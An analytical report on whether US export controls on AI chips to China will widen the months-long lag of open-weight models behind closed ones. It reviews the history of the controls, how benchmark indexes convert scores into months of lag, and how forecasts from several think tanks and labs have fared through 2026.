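# Will China's shortage of AI chips widen the gap between open and closed models?

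## Chip controls, open weights and the question

A large AI model is, in practical terms, a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them, along with fairly ordinary software and enough chips, can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers and sell access, while developers of open-weight models post the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In 2026 the most capable open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to those same companies, and forecasters disagree about whether the restrictions will push open models further behind. The question matters to Western developers deciding whether to hold back the weights of a strong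 model for a time before publishing them.

### Why publication is final

DeepSeek's V4, released as a preview in 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard drive. Once other people have copied such a file, the developer cannot delete or repair their copies, see how they use the model, or cut off someone who abuses it. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, for a tiny fraction of the original training cost.

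The developer of a closed model, or the developer's government, can cut off access to it. In mid-2026 a US directive suspended foreign access to the most advanced American models overnight. Kumar and Sahu's *Where Are They Now* places the suspension in the same line of policy as the chip controls. No directive could cut off access to V4 in this way, because its weights are open.

This is the case for delayed release, which means withholding a model's weights for some time after building it, usually until stronger models exist. The developer can still cut off access while the model is new and its dangers are least understood. But the delay restrains only that developer. If a rival publishes equally capable weights in the fifth month of a year-long delay, the remaining seven months protect little, because anyone who wants such a model can already get one. The value of delay therefore depends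 on how far behind the rivals are. This is usually measured by the lag, the number of months between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. If a chip shortage lengthens the lag, a delay protects for longer.

### What compute does

Compute is processing capacity, which in practice means AI chips and the time they run. Developers use it in four ways, and a shortage hurts some of these uses more than others.

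In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and each error slightly changes its weights. Thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, and the available compute roughly limits how large the model can be and how much text it can learn from. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the compute at this stage goes into generating the attempts.

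Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Developers use it to serve customers and to let a model work longer on hard problems, which often improves its answers. The remaining compute goes to experiments. Before committing to a large training run, researchers test designs, data mixtures and training methods at smaller scale and discard most of them, so a lab short of chips tests fewer ideas. Developers also use experiments to improve algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute.

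Training and inference favour different chips. Training speed usually depends on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while inference speed more often depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read the model's weights from its memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by IFP, a Washington think tank that warned against large sales, reports that Nvidia's H200 had about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, then the best Chinese chip. The two stages can also use different hardware. According to Kumar and Sahu, DeepSeek built V4 to run on Huawei and Cambricon chips, but accounts of its training are contested and point to a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei hardware.

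### The controls, from 2022 to December 2026

Export controls on AI chips require companies to get a US licence before supplying them. The current series began on October 7, 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

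Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to comply with the original export rules. They had slower links between chips but kept most of the processing power, and Chinese companies bought about 790,000 of them. DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made American AI stocks fall sharply in January 2025, mainly on stockpiled H800s. BIS had closed the loophole on October 17, 2023, explaining that the original rules still let China buy chips that could train models almost as well as cutting-edge chips could, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had far less processing power but fast memory, which made it weak for training but decent for inference.

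In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have controlled the export of certain model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the scheme. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed most of the scheme, including the export classification for weights, only in November 2026. It did so in a rule that also restricts large-scale remote use of chips by Chinese companies.

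China's access to Nvidia's H20 also changed several times in 2025. The administration halted sales in April by requiring a licence, then reversed itself in July. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that the approval of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 worried some members of Congress. Later in the year, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20, ostensibly to make companies adopt domestic chips.

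A much larger concession followed in December 2025, when Donald Trump, who had met Xi Jinping in October, announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule for reviewing applications case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, remained banned, but the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. IFP estimated that Chinese laboratories could use it to build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. IFP also estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut that ratio, which compares countries rather than companies, to below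 seven.

Sales on that scale never happened, mainly because of Beijing. In January 2026 the Chinese government ordered H200 imports blocked and told companies to buy the chips only if necessary. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on April 22 that Nvidia had not sold a single one to China. On July 14 another commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first limited deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted one at a time. The US allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips per company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

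Far fewer chips appear to have reached China than the US has approved for sale there. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a disclosure by a critic of the sales. Reuters reported that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200, so that quarter's sales cannot account for most of the Hong Kong stock. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips but gave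 no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

In early December 2026, Washington still licenses H200 sales case by case, Beijing restricts the imports, and Nvidia is not shipping. Congress may soon restrict sales further, though the proposed measures are not yet law. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said in November that consensus for limits was growing, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). One measure would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. A second would require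 companies to track exported chips, and a third would restrict chipmaking equipment, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

Both American and Chinese policy contribute to China's chip shortage. American rules keep Blackwell chips out, but for most of 2026 Chinese policy did more than American policy to keep H200s out. A forecast that attributes the shortage entirely to American policy has to assume that Beijing will keep refusing chips that Chinese companies want.

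### Three gaps

People who write about "the gap" in AI may mean any of three distances.

One gap is between American and Chinese models, whether or not their weights are published. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford estimate that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by more than 30 percentage points in May 2023 and by 2.7% in March 2026. They point out that the difference in chips grew over the same period. This makes it harder to argue that chips translate directly into capability, though a difference in test performance is not a lag in months and may not convert neatly into one.

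Another gap is between closed and open models, wherever their developers are. Because the best open models are currently Chinese, this gap is nearly the same as the national one, and the two are easy to confuse. If the leading Chinese companies stopped releasing their best weights, open models would fall further behind even though Chinese models were as good as before. If an American or European company released an open model stronger than any Chinese one, open models would catch up somewhat without any improvement in Chinese models. The lag depends on which developer anywhere is fastest to release strong open models, and chip controls on China slow only some of those developers.

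The last is the gap between the models a laboratory has released and the stronger ones it has not. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and an open model matches it in September. The open model is three months behind counting from release, but eight months behind counting from completion. The term "frontier", meaning the capability of the best models that exist at a given date, is ambiguous in the same way, because public tests can rank only models the public can use.

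A chip shortage need not change these distances together. Too little compute for training and experiments would hold back Chinese models, and also open models as long as Chinese companies are the ones publishing them. Even that effect might come late. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips. He argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. He thought China could match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and possibly clusters several times larger. He expected concentrating chips this way to stop working once a single model needed millions of them, perhaps by 2030. If he is right, the lag could stay flat for years despite a severe national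 shortage and then grow.

A shortage of chips for inference limits how many customers a Chinese company can serve. Kumar and Sahu find that scarce chips and slow connections between them hold back V4's adoption in China. Because V4's weights are published, a cloud company in Virginia can still run it on Blackwell chips that DeepSeek is not allowed to buy. The shortage would therefore reduce DeepSeek's revenue without making V4 less capable. It could still weaken the next model, because reinforcement learning uses inference during training.

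Abundant American chips could also widen the gap between open models and closed models that companies keep private. IFP suggests that if AI systems increasingly do AI research, the country with the most inference compute may hold the larger lead in capability. A company might then reserve its best model for its own researchers. Rivals could not use it for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, because they would not have access to those outputs. Open models could fall well behind that unreleased model while staying as close as ever to the ones on sale.

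## How far open models have trailed closed ones so far

In 2026 measurements, the best open-weight models trailed the best publicly available closed models by roughly two to eight months. Much of that spread, and some of the apparent changes since 2025, come from differences in the tests and in the rules for counting months.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. No benchmark covers everything a model can do, so evaluators combine many into an index. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this with item response theory, a method from school examinations. CAISI gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software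 then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and gave it a score of 800, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

An evaluator can measure an open model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3 with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, scored 337. The first public closed model to score that high was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, so the lag at release was 64 days. By December 3 the lag had grown to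 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 led the index with 368, but nobody can convert its 31-point lead into months until an open model scores 368.

The lag grows by a day each day and drops when a better open model comes out. Evaluators who measure it on release days, when it is lowest, therefore get a lower figure than those who average over every day, even for the same models.

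### General capability

In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about a year. GPT-4, for example, led open models for about 14 months until DeepSeek-V2 matched it. In October 2025 Epoch AI published a much lower estimate, an average gap of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap closed for a while in mid-2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about as well as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

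Epoch AI used a different procedure for January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Epoch recalculates its index many times from resampled benchmark results, and it counts the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those runs. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

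Artificial Analysis's indexes give shorter lags. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in June that DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it was released in December 2024. The lag at release was only 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Raschka's figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July, is 95 days, also measured at release.

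Raschka measured American open models separately. The strongest of them, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. If Chinese companies had released no open models, the lag on this index would have been about six months rather than three, unless a developer in a third country had done better than Amazon.

CAISI estimates longer lags. In May 2026, it put V4 Pro about eight months behind. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model comparable to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

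### Cyber skills and other specialised tests

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July, is the first estimate of the lag in cyber skills by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In its tests, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. On 70 short tasks, which included finding software flaws and breaking codes, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

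Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but stayed well short of the leading closed models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. On 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest models managed on 20 tasks on average. The two institutes did not estimate how many months behind these results put Kimi K3.

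At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a test by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models began solving parts of the test in early 2026, and that Kimi K3, an open model, had done so by August. That suggests a lag of around half a year.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, gave a similar result. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that it matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index, which combines only cyber tests. Anthropic's researchers suggest a slightly shorter lag. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic sells closed models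 and has an interest in how people see open ones. Its comparison is also looser than Epoch's, since two models can both build working exploits without being equally good at it.

Outside cybersecurity, Epoch AI tests how well models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about seven months on this test as of September 2026. AI scores on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and at that pace a seven-month lag equals about 36 percentage points.

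### Why the figures differ

Several evaluators tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and they reached very different lags for the same weights.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
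| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network (UK AISI) | none; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Benchmarks in four fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
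| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |

One cause is saturation. A benchmark can no longer separate strong models once they all score close to 100%. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's sets of competition mathematics problems. But on PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

Developers also tune their models to public benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, point out that a developer can write reinforcement-learning tasks that closely mimic those in a benchmark. They think Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their own composite of public tests, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it. Epoch cites evidence that open models do relatively worse on private tests, and warns that its own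 figures may therefore understate the gap. Tuning could explain much of the difference between the two-month gap on DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks and CAISI's eight-month gap, though DeepSeek may also have picked tests that suited V4 Pro.

CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny too. It says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Test conditions can also work against open models. UK AISI made no special effort to maximise their performance and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. CAISI found that mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

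Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the gap in points, as Stanford did when it found a 2.7% gap between American and Chinese models, or in months. A small difference in score can represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. Epoch's 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch still estimates a lag of four months, partly because it allows for noise and partly because scores at the frontier rise unevenly.

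The lag can shrink even while the difference in what open and closed models can do grows. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete. For closed models that length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag shrank to four, closed models could complete tasks 2.5 times as long.

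### Models the public cannot use

Most of the indexes leave out models that are available only to selected users. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and Raschka counts only those the public can use. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend software. CAISI tested it, and it scored 57% on a benchmark of exploit-writing, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2.

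Measuring the gap from a closed model's public release leaves out the time between the end of training and the release, which can add months. Cloutier and colleagues treat Fable 5 as the public release of Mythos and assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before that release. Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index 175 days after the release. If the assumed training date is right, Ergo caught up about 289 days, or more than nine months, after training ended.

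This makes the measured lag too short, but it changes the trend only if companies start holding models back for longer or shorter periods than before. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, which was longer than the wait for Mythos. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the wait can't be measured for a model that is never released. Chinese developers also wait before releasing models, which partly offsets the American delays. Moonshot, for instance, offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, but it must have finished training the model before July 16.

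### Has the lag widened since 2025?

The gap between open and closed models has probably not widened among models the public can use. Epoch's estimate of the average gap rose from 3.5 months to four, and Epoch called the newer gap slightly larger. But four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch calculated the two averages differently. The earlier figure averages over levels of capability reached since 2023, and the later one over days in 2026.

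Epoch also rescored the models between October 2025 and May 2026. In October, its index put OpenAI's o3 about six points below GPT-5's best score. By May, the same two models were less than three points apart. The average gaps Epoch reported, 7 points in October and 8 in May, are therefore on different scales. On September 1, after Kimi K3's release, Mozilla put the gap on Epoch's index at five points, which doesn't suggest that it is widening.

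UK AISI comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. The lag it found fell from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months for 2026. Raschka's release-day lags also fell, from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in May to six in July, but the July evaluation left out abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro had scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%.

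The evidence that the lag is shrinking fast is weak. In June, Dborin (2026) noted in *Prediction* that a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin did not trust the line either, since the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. By their count, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first strong agents of late 2025. They compare only three eras, so a different choice of starting model could change the pattern. They measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of each era, and closed developers have improved on that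 model by then.

Each of these trends depends on very few releases. Of the 324 open models in yaroslavvb's data, only 23 set a new record for open models. If Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro four weeks later, its lag at release would have been 92 days, nearly as long as Kimi K3's. Fitting a trend line through many models makes the result less sensitive to single releases, but scaling01, who favours that method, concedes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it also hides real breaks in the trend. With so little data, a change of a month or two in the public lag could easily go unnoticed, though a doubling would be much harder to miss.

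If open models have slowed recently, these measurements might not show it yet. GLM-5.2's four-month lag on short cyber tasks is relative to models from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Epoch's October estimate of a six- to seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of UK AISI's range. That could be an early sign that open models are taking longer to match the April jump, or it could reflect different tests.

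## The forecast that the gap will widen

The first US controls on AI chips are four years old, yet open models are probably no further behind than they were in 2025. People who expect the gap to widen reply that chip controls take years to affect models. They say Chinese developers have been relying on chips they bought earlier, so the shortage will show in their models only now or in the next few years.

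### Why the controls would take effect late

Export bans don't stop Chinese companies from using chips they have already stockpiled. Nvidia earned more than $9 billion from sales to China in the year that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took to close the loophole in its October 2022 rules, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, credits the success of DeepSeek's R1 to such a stockpile. It wrote in *Why America Wins* that similar successes would be harder to repeat.

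A stockpile of chips becomes less useful over time because leading models need more and more compute. Egan reports that the compute used to train notable models doubles about every five and a half months. At that rate, a company that bought just enough chips to train a leading model would have less than a quarter of the chips needed to train one a year later, and about a twentieth after two years.

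A new data centre takes about a year to fill, so the chips Nvidia delivers in one year mostly contribute to models released the next. A rule that stops China from buying a new generation of chips might therefore have no visible effect until American companies have installed those chips and released models trained on them.

After that, the advantage might reinforce itself, because labs also need chips to run experiments. Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", and it expects this effect to strengthen as AI models do more of the research.

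The AI Futures Project thinks China could not make up for scarce chips with more researchers. In its model, AI systems that multiplied the supply of top researchers by a thousand would speed up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers would be waiting for chips to test their ideas on. The two- to fourfold advantage in talent that the group grants China for the sake of argument would therefore make little difference. The estimate extrapolates to conditions that nobody has observed, but it explains why the group considers compute so important.

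### What the forecasters predicted

Kevin Xu, a technology investor, made the forecast with the earliest deadline. He predicted that the gap would widen in 2026 as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came into use. American companies can buy those chips but Chinese companies cannot, so his forecast directly applies the timing argument. Xu may hold investments that depend on the outcome.

In July 2025, Egan forecast that "the AI capability gap between the United States and China should widen" if technical trends hold and the controls increasingly hinder China, but did not say by when. The report lists several things that could prevent this. Smugglers were getting chips into China, and Beijing had put close to $100 billion into its main semiconductor fund. American companies also risked running short of electricity, with new data centres in Virginia waiting four to seven years for a grid connection. The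 forecast supports the policies CNAS proposed in the report, which were stricter enforcement of the controls and more American data centres abroad.

*Why America Wins* mainly predicts that America's lead over China will stay the same rather than grow. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, written in 2025, China trails by three to six months through 2028. The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one, and expected these shares to change little through 2027. Chinese companies paid about 60% more for compute than they would have without export controls, and in 2025 they were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. The group judged that these disadvantages would only keep the ratio where it was.

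In the scenario, America's fivefold advantage in compute gives it only a short lead because American companies divide their chips among themselves. China begins to concentrate its compute in 2026, until a single national project holds 10% of the world's total. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, only 1.5 to 2 times as much.

The group predicted a wider gap only if Washington enforced the controls properly. In that case, the United States would have a strong lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or later. If enforcement stayed weak, a slight US lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030 as China learned to make its own chips. The group campaigns on AI policy but has no chips or models to sell. It says it worries most about AI systems that do not share human goals, and would prefer an international agreement to a race.

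Anthropic published its forecast in May 2026 as two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing, so China matches a major American advance of 2028 only in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind. The difference is policy, because the longer lead would require the United States to stop chip smuggling, block Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment and curb distillation.

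Anthropic supports the premise of a growing compute ratio with an analysis of company plans. By that analysis, Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic does not show how it gets from such figures to 12 to 24 months, so the range is best read as a judgement. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with the Chinese developers and the policies it recommends would limit their supply of chips and their ability to learn from its models.

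These forecasts are all about the gap between American and Chinese models, and none is specifically about open weights. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are already moving away from publishing their best models.

### The warnings of November 2026

On November 27, 2026, the technology site Tom's Hardware published an analysis, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). According to its headline, Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Nine months is only the upper limit, and the headline gives no date or test by which to judge the forecast.

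The day before, Reuters had reported that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said the new US rule on overseas computing, in force since November 19, could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. That would put Kimi K4 at around mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

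These reports offer limited direct evidence for the chip argument. The source who explained why GLM-5.5 had already been delayed partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. The delay from the chip rule was still a prediction, as was Moonshot's delay, which also depended on a complete loss of access. Moonshot was looking for capacity in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers, and Z.ai had partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. All the sources were anonymous, so their interests are hard to judge.

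A delay to a flagship model also need not lengthen the lag by the same number of months, because any developer can release smaller updates that can keep the lag down in the meantime. On November 23, for example, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times that size.

By Raschka's measurements, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released on September 1, 2026, so the lag would reach nine months on June 1, 2027, if nobody published a stronger open model before then. Moonshot's worst case makes this conceivable, but every other open developer would also have to fail to beat K3.1 Pro. By CAISI's method, a nine-month lag would be only a small increase, since CAISI had already put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May.

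Press coverage has changed much faster than the measured gap. In July, just after Kimi K3 came out, the South China Morning Post published *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). By late November, The Information had published *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Yet on Raschka's index, the lag in early December was almost the same as when Kimi K3 came out.

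### How the forecasts have done

Xu's forecast is for the end of 2026, and so far the evidence is against it. UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills fell between 2025 and 2026, and so did lags at release on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap between open models and the closed models that companies keep private could still have widened, though Anthropic's researchers thought models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived within five months.

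Xu may only have been early. If data centres take a year to fill, many of the Blackwell chips delivered in 2026 will contribute to models released in 2027. In that case his original date was wrong, and the forecast needs a new one before anybody can test it again.

Egan's forecast has not come true either, though its conditions have only partly held. The United States relaxed its limits on chip sales soon after Egan wrote, so the 16 months since are a poor test of what steadily tighter controls would do.

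The AI Futures Project's forecast of a steady gap has been the most accurate so far. Epoch AI puts the gap at four months, which is within the forecast range of three to six, and UK AISI's range of four to seven months overlaps with it. But the group's premise that China would begin pooling its compute in 2026 looks doubtful, because in November Moonshot and Z.ai were still building separate flagship models and finding their own chips. Either a Chinese developer can stay close with a much smaller share of the world's compute than the group assumed, or something other than compute, such as distillation, is making up the difference.

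An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presents the chip controls as a warning to anyone who wants to restrict the export of AI models. It says that three years of escalating restrictions "did not open a durable Chinese gap" and that the gap narrowed. That observation is accurate, but it can't show what would have happened without the controls. Chinese models might have caught up completely.

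Anthropic's explanation is that the controls had loopholes. It cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In July the company again urged tighter controls, saying that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

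If Anthropic is right, part of the timing argument has to change. Chinese companies that rent up-to-date chips abroad do not depend on an ageing stockpile from 2023, so they will run short only when they lose the rented chips. For them, the delay would start on November 19, 2026, when the rule on overseas computing came into force, and the first models to show the rule's full effect would appear during 2027.

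The rule also gives the forecast a fairer test than it has had. Supporters of the forecast can blame loopholes for any narrowing of the gap, but Washington has now tried to close one of the largest. If the rule does cut Chinese developers off from foreign data centres and open models are still three to six months behind at the end of 2027, loopholes will be a much weaker explanation for why the gap didn't widen. If Chinese companies find ways around the rule, the result will be weak evidence either way.

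### What the forecast has to assume

The gap will widen only if the ratio of American to Chinese training compute keeps growing. Supporters usually cite other measures, such as the performance of single chips. David Feith, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Anthropic's figures for Huawei compare the total output of two companies. None of these figures show how much compute the leading American and Chinese laboratories each put into their next model. American companies could use most of their extra chips to serve customers, and, as the AI Futures Project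 expected, a Chinese company could gather a large share of a small national supply.

The ratio could also stop growing. Experts quoted by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said tighter curbs reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chipmaking. Anthropic sees little evidence that this will challenge the American lead, and the AI Futures Project did not expect large Chinese production before the early 2030s. If both are right, domestic chips will come too late to prevent a wider gap in 2027 or 2028.

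In written testimony for a House committee hearing in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that export controls and limited capital both restrict Chinese laboratories' access to compute. A laboratory that cannot afford more chips would fall behind even if Washington lifted the controls, so a widening gap would not by itself prove that the controls caused it.

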